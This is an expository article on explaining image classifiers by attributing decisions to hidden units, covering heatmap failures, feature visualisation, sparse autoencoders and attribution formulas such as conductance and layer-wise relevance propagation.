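# Explaining a Classifier's Decisions by Attribution to Its Hidden Units

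## From pixel heatmaps to hidden units

Attribution to hidden units explains a single decision of a neural network by dividing the credit for it among the network's internal parts. Researchers have developed the method mainly for image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "Labrador retriever". The more familiar method divides the credit among the photograph's pixels and displays the result as a heatmap. A heatmap shows which part of the image mattered, but not what the network detected there, such as the shape of an ear or only the texture of the fur. Attribution to hidden units is an attempt to identify what the network detected.

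### Layers, channels and logits

GoogLeNet, the classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*, is a convenient example. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Its output is 1,000 raw scores called logits, one for each class in a standard image-recognition contest. A logit can be of any size and either sign. A last step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest logit gets the largest probability.

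The network has 22 layers with adjustable weights between its input and output. Most are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detectors at every position of the image. At each position, a detector multiplies the numbers in a small window by its weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A detector applied across the whole image is called a channel, and its output at one position is called an activation. Nobody decides in advance what a channel should detect. That is a by-product of training, which adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels.

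You can picture the activations of one layer as a box, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the channels. In GoogLeNet, the grid of positions gets coarser with depth and the number of channels grows. An early layer has 112 by 112 positions and 64 channels, a layer well up the network has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, and the top layer has 7 by 7 positions and 1,024 channels. What the channels respond to also changes, from edges near the input to textures and then to ears, snouts and legs.

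These in-between layers are called hidden layers. A hidden unit is any part of them that can receive a score: a single neuron (one channel at one position), a whole channel, or a combination of these.

In its final step, GoogLeNet averages each of the 1,024 top channels over its 49 positions and multiplies each average by a weight for the class in question. The logit is the sum of these products plus a constant, so each product is one channel's share of the credit. Several layers of nonlinear computation separate lower units from the logit, so dividing the credit among them requires an attribution method.

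### Attribution and the pixel heatmap

Such methods are called attribution methods. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a network *F*, an input *x* with *n* components, and a second input *x′* called the baseline, an attribution is a list of *n* numbers, the *i*-th of which is the contribution of component *i* to the output *F*(*x*). The baseline is needed because attributing an output to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. Many methods are also designed for completeness, the property that the contributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). For example, if a class scores 2 on the black picture and 9 on the photograph, the contributions must sum to 7, and some of them may be negative.

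When the components are pixels, the natural way to display 50,000 shares is to overlay them on the photograph as a heatmap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes the heatmap as an image of the same format as the input.

The information missing from a pixel heatmap is easiest to see when decisions differ but their heatmaps look alike. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three portraits that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. All three heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes. Scores for the hidden channels distinguish the three cases: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the oldest.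 Rudin (2018) gives a more extreme example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She adds that researchers tend to print only the heatmap for the correct class, so readers don't see this similarity.

Even the location that a heatmap highlights is less reliable evidence than it looks. Heatmaps owe part of their reputation to a case in which one highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, apparently because the classifier had learned the watermark instead of the horse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in a controlled experiment in *Feature salience*. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark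 on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermark. The first group of classifiers came to rely on the watermark, and their accuracy dropped sharply once it no longer went with dogs. But five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups, including the classifiers trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its region received, while whether it had predicted the class in training accounted for at most 3%. Signed maps might do somewhat better, since Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the shares, but a highlighted watermark is still poor evidence that the network uses it.

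Class activation maps, a popular family of heatmaps, have a different defect. These methods take the channels of a late layer, weight each channel by its importance for the class, and add the weighted activations into one map. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network built so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. Seven of the eight methods they tried still marked that strip as important. The problem is that most of these methods give a channel one weight for the whole image, even if later layers use the channel in one place and ignore it in another. The eighth method, HiResCAM, assigned the strip zero importance, so this fault is avoidable. But all of these methods have a score for every channel, and they lose the information about which channels contributed when they add the channels together.

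### The 2018 proposal

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping that information. Their article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, appeared in the online journal Distill and used GoogLeNet throughout. They doubted that pixels are sensible units for attribution, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, a pixel changes with brightness and contrast, and it is far removed from an idea like "Labrador retriever". So they moved attribution to the hidden layers. One can then ask whether the floppy ear detected at a given spot mattered for the label, instead of whether the colour of a given pixel did.

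Answering the question requires a picture of the pattern that drives each channel and a score for the channel's effect on a logit. The article collects the pictures into a "semantic dictionary" and computes the scores with a simple linear estimate, though it leaves the choice of formula open. In a blog post announcing the work, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) contrast saying that neuron 538 fired a little, which is of little help even to experts, with saying that the floppy-ear detector fired. With the score added, the explanation is that a channel in the middle of the network responds to a floppy ear, and this response raises the logit for "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

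The code that the group released with Lucid, its software library for visualising networks, gives an idea of the numbers. One example takes a photograph of a dog and a cat and sorts the activations of a single layer, the one with 528 channels, into six groups. It then estimates how much each group adds to two logits:

| Group, from left to right in the image | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" |
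|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | +3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | +0.71 | +0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | +1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | +0.77 |

The first two groups provide most of the support for the Labrador, and the last two favour the cat. Group 4 raises the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" by almost the same amount, so it does little to explain why one label beat the other. Group 3 lowers both scores but helps the Labrador because it lowers the cat's score more. A list of contributions to a single class would not show either effect.

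These are demonstrations on chosen photographs, and the article itself calls its displays speculative. It uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", so the proposal was first tried on a network well suited to it.

### Three ways to slice the cube

How a layer's activations are divided before scoring determines what the explanation can show. The layer just described can be divided into 196 positions, 528 channels or 103,488 single neurons.

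Scoring by position means adding up all the channels at each of the 196 positions. Because the result is a coarse heatmap, the ear, the fur and the edge of the sofa may all fall within one cell, and the cell's total does not separate them.

Scoring by channel means adding up each detector's effect over the whole image. The explanation can now identify the floppy ear, but it no longer shows whether the response came from the dog's head or from a fold in a blanket. Opposite effects can also cancel, so a channel that raises the logit by 3 in one corner and lowers it by 3 in another gets a total of zero, like a channel that did nothing. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found that in the early layers of ResNet-50, another standard classifier, channels with large positive contributions tend to have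 large negative ones as well. The link weakens with depth, so a single total per channel is a better summary near the output than near the input.

Scoring every neuron separately loses nothing, and produces more than a hundred thousand numbers for one layer and one class.

Channels are the usual compromise, but there are still too many for a person to take in. The nine main blocks of GoogLeNet have 5,488 output channels in total, so a full account of one logit for one photograph would be a list of 5,488 signed numbers, each with its own picture to interpret. Olah and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to go through the long tail of channels with slight effects. Rudin, citing psychological research, says people can handle seven items at once, plus or minus two.

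A short list of units may carry most of the content. Melander and colleagues computed channel contributions for 50,000 images and found that each decision depended mostly on a small subset of channels, more so in later layers. The contributions were also more concentrated than the activations. The most active channels are not necessarily the most important, since a highly active channel can lower the score or barely affect it. Olah and colleagues shorten the list by merging units that act together into a handful of groups for each image. The system in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) ranks concepts by their effect on the predicted class, keeps the top three, and marks the image patches that activate them most, which restores some information about location. Any shortened list leaves something out, and the omitted part may not be negligible.

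### What a legible explanation requires

An explanation by hidden units is legible if reading it leaves a person with a correct idea of why the network gave its answer. This is a stronger requirement than readability, and it depends on three conditions.

The units must have stable meanings. If the "floppy ear" channel also responds to folded cloth, then the sentence "the floppy ear raised the Labrador score" is false for some photographs, even if the number attached to it is accurate. Olah and colleagues found many neurons in GoogLeNet without a clean meaning, including some that respond to a mixture of ideas such as cats and cars. They reply that an imperfect detector can still be worth treating as a detector, and that its misfires can be interesting. This is fair for occasional misfires, but less convincing for a unit with two unrelated meanings, because its label is routinely wrong.

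The scores must also match what the network does. This is hard partly because reasonable rules can divide the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gives all the credit to the first input, while a rule borrowed from economics splits it evenly, and they concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". Moving inside the network does not by itself solve this problem. Integrated Gradients was among the methods that highlighted the unused watermarks, and Melander and colleagues apply the same method to hidden channels. Olah and colleagues expect attribution to behave better between high-level units and the output than between pixels and the output, but this does not follow from the definition and needs to be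 tested.

Finally, the account must be small enough for a person to use correctly. An explanation that captured everything a model computes would be the model itself, Rudin argues, so any lesser explanation must be wrong somewhere. She mainly objects to fitting a second, simpler model to imitate the first. The objection applies only partly to attribution, because attribution divides up the network's own output. But it returns when someone keeps only the top five of 5,488 scores. Whether those five mislead depends on what readers infer from them, which only experiments with readers can settle.

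If an explanation correctly shows that a classifier relies on a watermark, the classifier's owner will want to fix it. Achtibat and colleagues switch off the channels responsible and observe how the prediction changes. This is a good test of the diagnosis, but it may not fix the classifier, since the same channels may serve other classes and other channels may carry the same signal. In practice, it seems rare for people to go from finding a problem to fixing it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues complain in a position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, that explanations seldom influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. Olah and colleagues had suggested a more ambitious use, in which people would give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions and training would act on that feedback. They also saw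 the risk that a network trained this way may learn only to look right in the explanation.

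## What a hidden unit stands for

In an explanation such as "the floppy-ear detector raised the Labrador score", the attribution method measures only how much the channel raised the score. Researchers have to find out separately what each channel detects.

### Pictures, examples and labels

Researchers can find out what a channel detects by generating an image that activates it strongly, a method called feature visualisation. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the channel's activation, and shifts every pixel in the direction that raises it. The program repeats these calculations and shifts many times. For a channel that detects floppy ears, this produces a picture full of ear-like shapes.

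*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses pictures optimised to activate a channel because photographs can be misleading. If the photographs that activate a channel all show dogs on lawns, a viewer cannot tell whether the channel responds to the dogs or to the grass. Almost everything in an optimised picture helps raise the activation. But the picture shows only one way to activate the channel, so a second meaning can go unnoticed unless the program also generates deliberately different pictures.

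A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the channel most. A channel has an activation at every position, so the researcher first has to reduce these to one score per photograph. Achtibat and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Adding the activations favours photographs in which the pattern appears in many places, while taking the largest one favours photographs with a single strong response, which may cover an area too small for a viewer to spot easily.

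Both methods leave the naming to a person. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, automates it with photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and materials. A program measures how far the region where a channel is active overlaps each kind of outline, then names the channel after the concept with the best overlap. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of channels across networks. However, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the method cannot assign a concept outside its labelled list.

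A semantic dictionary uses the optimised pictures to explain a single photograph. For a chosen position, such as the dog's ear, it lists the activations from largest to smallest, each beside the picture for its channel. Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to words because naming a channel loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them, and a single label would merge them. Other patterns are familiar but have no name, like the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. Some may correspond to no human idea at all. But readers have to interpret the pictures themselves, and two readers may interpret the same channel differently.

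### Examples chosen by relevance

The photographs that activate a channel most are not necessarily the ones in which it matters for the decision. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose Relevance Maximisation, or RelMax, which chooses examples by relevance, the signed share of a class score that an attribution method assigns to the channel. In the version that adds up positions, the usual method ranks each photograph *x* by

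Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(*x*),

where *z*ᵢ is the channel's activation at position *i*. RelMax ranks it by

Σᵢ *R*ᵢ(*x* | *y*),

where *R*ᵢ is that position's share of the score for class *y*. Because the class appears in the formula, the same channel can have a different set of examples for every class.

Channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, illustrates the difference. The photographs that activate it most suggest that it detects white strokes. The examples chosen by relevance are more specific. For "safe", "whistle" and "can opener", the channel responds to watermarks in fine white lettering. For "puma" it responds to the whiskers, and for "spiderweb" to the web.

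Relevance also separates channels that look interchangeable by activation. Achtibat and colleagues compared the activation maps of the channels in one layer of VGG-16 and found a cluster that responds to buttons, keys and, less expectedly, roofing shingles. They then computed the relevance of four of these channels for a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop:

| Channel | What its examples show | Effect on "remote control" | Effect on "laptop computer" |
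|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | For | Against |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | For | Against |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Against | For |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | None, or weakly against |

Channel 446 is active on the remote control but contributes nothing to its score. It is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". All four channels could fairly be called button detectors, but "the network detected buttons" would poorly explain either label, because the two classes differ in the kind of button.

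RelMax examples inherit any error in the attribution method, and they leave out patterns that activate the channel without affecting the class. They show more clearly how the classifier uses a channel for a particular class, but examples chosen by activation are still the better guide to everything the channel detects.

### Where single channels fail

The button channels show that one concept can be spread over several units. A single unit can also have several unrelated meanings, as GoogLeNet's cat-and-car neurons do. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects the early focus on single units with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. Researchers have since found polysemantic neurons in artificial networks and in brains.

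A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activations across many neurons. A layer with 768 channels can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The features interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are present at once.

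If this is correct, both failures occur because each feature involves many channels and each channel contributes to many features. Naming and scoring directions then makes more sense than naming and scoring channels, if someone can find the directions.

### Groups for one image, vectors for one concept

The six groups in the earlier example of the dog and the cat came from non-negative matrix factorisation. This method arranges the layer's activations for one photograph in a table with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. It then approximates this table as closely as possible by the product of two smaller ones. The first has 196 rows and 6 columns and shows where each group is active. The second has 6 rows and 528 columns and shows which channels make up each group. Neither of these tables may contain negative numbers. Olah and colleagues found that this restriction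 made the groups more independent and meaningful, although it also makes the fit less exact.

They factorised the activations, which prioritises what the network detected, whereas factorising the attributions would prioritise what caused the decision. Either way, the explanation omits whatever the six groups fail to reproduce. A bigger problem is that each photograph needs its own set of groups, so nobody can test a group's name on other images or build up a stock of groups with known meanings.

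Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts from the concept. A researcher who wants to know whether stripes matter for "zebra" collects photographs with and without stripes and records a layer's activations for both sets. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction from the unstriped side to the striped side. The researcher tests whether a small step along this vector raises the zebra logit.

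Concept vectors come with a name and apply to any photograph. But TCAV can't discover new concepts, because it only tests those that somebody thought of and found examples for. Sharma (2026) notes in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* that the relevant cues may be peculiar to one dataset or hard to list in advance. The examples can also mislead. If most of the striped photographs were taken outdoors, the vector may partly represent "outdoors". More generally, Sharkey and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on activations detect correlations and do not identify causes.

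### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for reusable directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Sharma trained one on a classifier that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The last convolutional stage of this classifier has 768 channels at each of 49 positions, so every photograph supplies 49 lists of 768 activations. Sharma subtracted the average activations first. Call one of the resulting lists *x*. The encoder turns it into 8,192 feature activations *z*:

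*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to recover the original list:

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*₈₁₉₂*d*₈₁₉₂

Each *d* is a column of the table *D* and holds one feature's direction, a pattern across the 768 channels. Its *z* is the strength of that feature at this position. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the loss:

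loss = mean squared error(*x̂*, *x*) + *λ* · mean(|*z*|)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder uses as few as possible. The weight *λ*, here 0.01, sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and instead sets all but the *k* largest feature activations to zero.

After training, a researcher names the features as they would name channels, usually from the image patches that activate them most. Unlike the groups from matrix factorisation, the features are the same for every photograph.

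The autoencoder's features do not capture all of the layer's information. Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but those that Colin and colleagues trained on six other vision models reproduced between 71% and 90%. The training loss also contains nothing about human concepts, so whether the features mean anything to people is an empirical question. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list the known failures. One concept may split into several features, a general feature may miss cases that more specialised features cover, and concepts that often occur together may merge into one feature.

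### Evidence from vision models

Most of the evidence concerns vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and update a list of activations for each patch from layer to layer. Kim, Kim and colleagues carried out the largest annotation effort in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference. They studied three models: a transformer trained on labelled images, CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. For each layer, they sampled 640 visualisations of neurons and autoencoder features and rated them without knowing which were neurons and which were features. A recognisable pattern scored 1, a doubtful one 0.5 and none 0. Sixteen students with no specialised knowledge of the field did the same. Both the researchers and the students rated features above neurons in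 every layer.

Kim and colleagues annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Features in early layers tend to respond to colours, lines and corners, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One feature in the middle of the network responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features that respond to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

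These ratings record whether people recognised a pattern, which may not be the pattern the feature responds to. Colin and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with 13,400 responses from 377 participants and features from six vision transformers. Participants saw an optimised picture of a feature and nine photographs that activate it strongly, with heatmaps of where it responds. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images. It was about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images with captions.

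Other participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Confidence was a poor predictor of success. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings of the six models, but its features came last for both clicking accuracy and agreement between descriptions. The best predictor was how tightly a feature's response is concentrated in one part of the image, though this finding is tentative because it rests on only six models.

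Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in older tests, which asked people to pick which of two new images activates a unit. Participants saw examples that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. When the researchers replaced the strong examples with middling ones that carried almost no information, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Participants could rule out one image because it resembled the weak examples. This advantage differs in size between networks, so the older scores can't be compared across them.

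Automatic measures would be cheaper than human studies, but their results are inconsistent. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models and three datasets. All reconstructed the activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variation. To measure interpretability, the group had a language model read captions of image patches, propose what a feature responds to, and predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This score was unrelated to a second measure, which is higher when a feature responds to images that resemble each other. Low correlations may be partly due to captions that omit visual detail. The group's check against human judgement was small, with 16 people and two features.

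Klotz and colleagues compared features with concepts that people had already labelled, such as the colours and patterns of birds. Combinations of up to three features matched a concept better than the best single feature did, as one would expect if concepts are split across features. They then edited photographs to change only one attribute, for example turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For TopK autoencoders trained on the bird photographs, matches kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A feature can apparently match a concept across a whole dataset and still fail to respond when the concept itself changes.

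### Stability across training runs

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that in an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared when training started from different random weights. Features varied more between training runs in TopK autoencoders than in those trained with a sparsity penalty.

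The figures for vision depend on what counts as the same feature. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six models and counted a feature as stable if the second dictionary contained a direction within 60 degrees of it. By this generous standard, the share of stable features ranged from 50% in CLIP to 84% in DINOv2. Leaving out the unstable features hardly changed how well people located the rest, so stability and legibility seem to be separate properties.

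Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a stricter test based on what the features do. Li paired each feature with its closest counterpart from another run, removed each separately, and compared the resulting changes in the vision model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of 2,560 pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No feature passed when its counterpart came from an autoencoder whose directions had stayed random.

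Pairs of features with similar directions did not always pass the test. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 most closely matched pairs failed. Two features can add the same pattern to the activations but at different places in the image.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect. But unstable features are more than noise, because groups of them span the same space of activations from run to run, even though each run divides that space differently. Two equally good autoencoders can therefore produce different lists of contributors to the same decision. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to break up the activations, rather than as a complete list of what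 the network uses.

### Coherent examples and the decision

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes naming features based on the images or regions that activate them most as common practice in vision. Such examples show what appears when a feature is active, but not necessarily what causes the activity or results from it. Even a stable feature with convincing examples may therefore have little to do with the classifier's decision.

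Transformers make it especially hard to tell what causes a feature to respond from what merely accompanies the response, because their layers pass information between patches. A feature can therefore respond at one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) measures this in CLIP by starting with a blank image and putting the original patches back one at a time. A feature's activation recovered much faster when the patches returned in order of their estimated influence on the feature than in order of how strongly the feature had responded at each one. *From Activation to Intervention* instead proposes shifting the patch activations along the feature's direction and converting the result back into an image, so that a viewer can see what the feature adds.

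Finding out how a feature affects the decision requires a separate test, such as the one run on Sharma's aircraft classifier. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable themes, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most. Blurring such a patch and its immediate surroundings lowered the logit of the correct class by 4.5 on average, compared with 1.1 for a random region of the same size, and changed the predicted class in 22% of cases. Setting the feature itself to zero at all 49 positions lowered the logit by only 0.098 and never changed the prediction.

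Blurring removes everything the classifier could have used in that region, while zeroing a single feature leaves any others that carry the same evidence, so the two interventions are not equivalent. Sharma also chose the eight features by hand, so they may not be typical. Still, coherent examples were a poor guide to the size of the effect. The most influential of the eight responds to the wings and engines of aircraft, and all 50 of its top patches come from Boeing 747s. Suppressing that feature everywhere lowered the correct logit by 0.237.

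## Scoring a unit's contribution and testing the score

The direct way to measure a unit's contribution to a decision is to remove the unit and run the network again. For one photograph in GoogLeNet, that means 5,488 extra runs, one for each channel. Attribution formulas estimate all the contributions at once from far fewer runs, and researchers check some of the estimates by removing units.

### Gradient times activation

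Imagine cutting the classifier in two at a hidden layer. The lower part turns a photograph *x* into the layer's list of activations, *h*(*x*). The upper part, *g*, turns that list into the logit, so *F*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). The gradient ∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ is the rate at which the logit rises when the activation of unit *j* rises slightly and the rest of the layer stays the same. The cheapest score multiplies the two:

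gradient times activation = *h*ⱼ(*x*) · ∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ

If a neuron that detects floppy ears has an activation of 3 and the logit rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the neuron's score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. One backward pass computes this gradient for every unit, and a channel's score is the sum of the scores at its positions.

The formula assumes that the gradient is constant between the current activation and zero. Two networks, each with one hidden unit and a baseline activation of 0, show how this assumption can fail.

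In the first, the output is min(*h*, 1) and *h* = 2. The output is 1 and would be 0 without the unit, so the unit's score should be 1. But the output stays at 1 for any *h* above 1, so the gradient at *h* = 2 is 0 and so is the score. This problem, called saturation, can make a unit look useless because the network already has more than enough of the evidence the unit provides.

In the second case, the output is max(*h* − 1, 0) and *h* = 1.1, so the output is 0.1, again entirely due to the unit. The gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the true change. The formula also counts the activation below the threshold, which had no effect.

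Both examples depend on a threshold, which a network creates by adding constants to its weighted sums. In a network of only weighted sums and ReLUs, without constants, doubling a layer's activations doubles the logit. The gradient then stays the same as the activations shrink together towards zero, and the layer's scores add up exactly to the logit. Ordinary classifiers have constants, so neither result is guaranteed for them.

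### Averaging along a path

Integrated Gradients, the pixel method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many images between a baseline *x′* and the photograph *x*. These images are

*x*(*α*) = *x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*),

with *α* running from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, they are copies of the photograph that gradually brighten. The share of pixel *i* is

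(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*(*α*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*,

the average gradient along the path times the change in the pixel.

Two groups adapted this idea to hidden units in 2018. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined internal influence as

∫ ∂*g*/∂*h*ⱼ · *P*(*x*) d*x*,

where the gradient is taken at the activations *h*(*x*) and *P* is a probability distribution over images. It is the average gradient over whatever images the user wants to explain. *P* can be concentrated on one photograph, cover all photographs of cats, or spread evenly over the path from the baseline to one photograph. The user also chooses the output that *g* computes. To find out why a network said "sports car" and not "convertible", Leino and colleagues used the difference between the network's scores for the two classes, and the most influential channel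 picked out the car's hard top. The same change of output would remove the contribution of a group like the fourth in the earlier dog-and-cat table, which raised both logits almost equally.

Internal influence measures the output's sensitivity to a unit, so it leaves out how much the unit's activation changed. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that this omission can give the score the wrong sign. Suppose a unit's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the network outputs that activation unchanged. The unit has lowered the output by 1, but its internal influence is +1.

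Their alternative, conductance, is the part of the Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through the unit:

conductance = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*(*α*))/∂*h*ⱼ · ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The first derivative in the formula is the effect of the unit on the logit, and the second is the effect of pixel *i* on the unit. The sum runs over all pixels. Without the sum, the formula gives the part of pixel *i*'s credit that passes through the unit. Plotting this value for every pixel gives a heatmap for that unit alone.

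Conductance was slow to compute in this form. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. By the chain rule, Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) · ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ is simply the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path. Conductance therefore equals

∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*(*α*))/∂*h*ⱼ · d*h*ⱼ/d*α* d*α*.

They call this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. In practice, a program divides the path into *n* steps and computes

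Σₖ ∂*F*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂*h*ⱼ · [*h*ⱼ(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) − *h*ⱼ(*x*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)],

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* steps and *k* runs from 1 to *n*. Each term is the gradient times the latest change in activation.

In the saturated example, suppose the activation rises evenly from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until the activation reaches 1, then 0, so conductance is correctly 1. Estimating conductance with five steps gives 0.8, and using 25 steps gives 0.96. In the second example, the gradient is nonzero only over the last stretch, from 1 to 1.1, and conductance is 0.1.

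Conductance also satisfies completeness. At each point on the path, the effects of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the logit, so their total over the whole path is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). This holds for any layer that all information from the image must pass through.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each of those shares in turn, until it reaches the pixels. Let *h*ᵢ be the activation of a lower unit, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight connecting it to unit *j* in the next layer, and *z*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ the amount it adds to that unit's input. If *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, the amount it passes down to *i* is

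*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ, where *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ.

The relevance of unit *i* is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units above it. For example, if two lower units add 3 and −1 to the input of a unit with relevance 6, they receive relevance of 9 and −3. The total is still 6, but the individual shares grow when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Common variants of the rule limit this growth.

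Because no relevance is lost between layers, the shares in each layer add up to the logit, which gives completeness without an explicit baseline. This holds for the rule as written, which ignores the constants that layers add. If *z*ⱼ includes the constant, part of the relevance goes to the constant. In the second one-unit example, the unit then gets 1.1 and the constant gets −1, so the unit has the same score as under gradient times activation.

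Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the conditional version developed by Achtibat and colleagues, lets relevance pass through only the chosen channel of a layer:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *δ*ⱼ · *R*ⱼ

Here *δ*ⱼ is 1 if unit *j* belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Nothing changes above this layer, so the channel's own score is the same as under ordinary LRP. Below this layer, only the chosen channel's relevance continues to the pixels. For a "fur" channel, for example, the heatmap shows which pixels contribute to "dog" through "fur", and its values add up to the channel's share of the "dog" logit. Users can restrict several layers at once, and each heatmap still takes one backward pass.

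The table below compares the scores on the two examples. The internal influence scores assume that *P* covers the path evenly and that the activation rises at a steady rate. The LRP scores leave out the constant.

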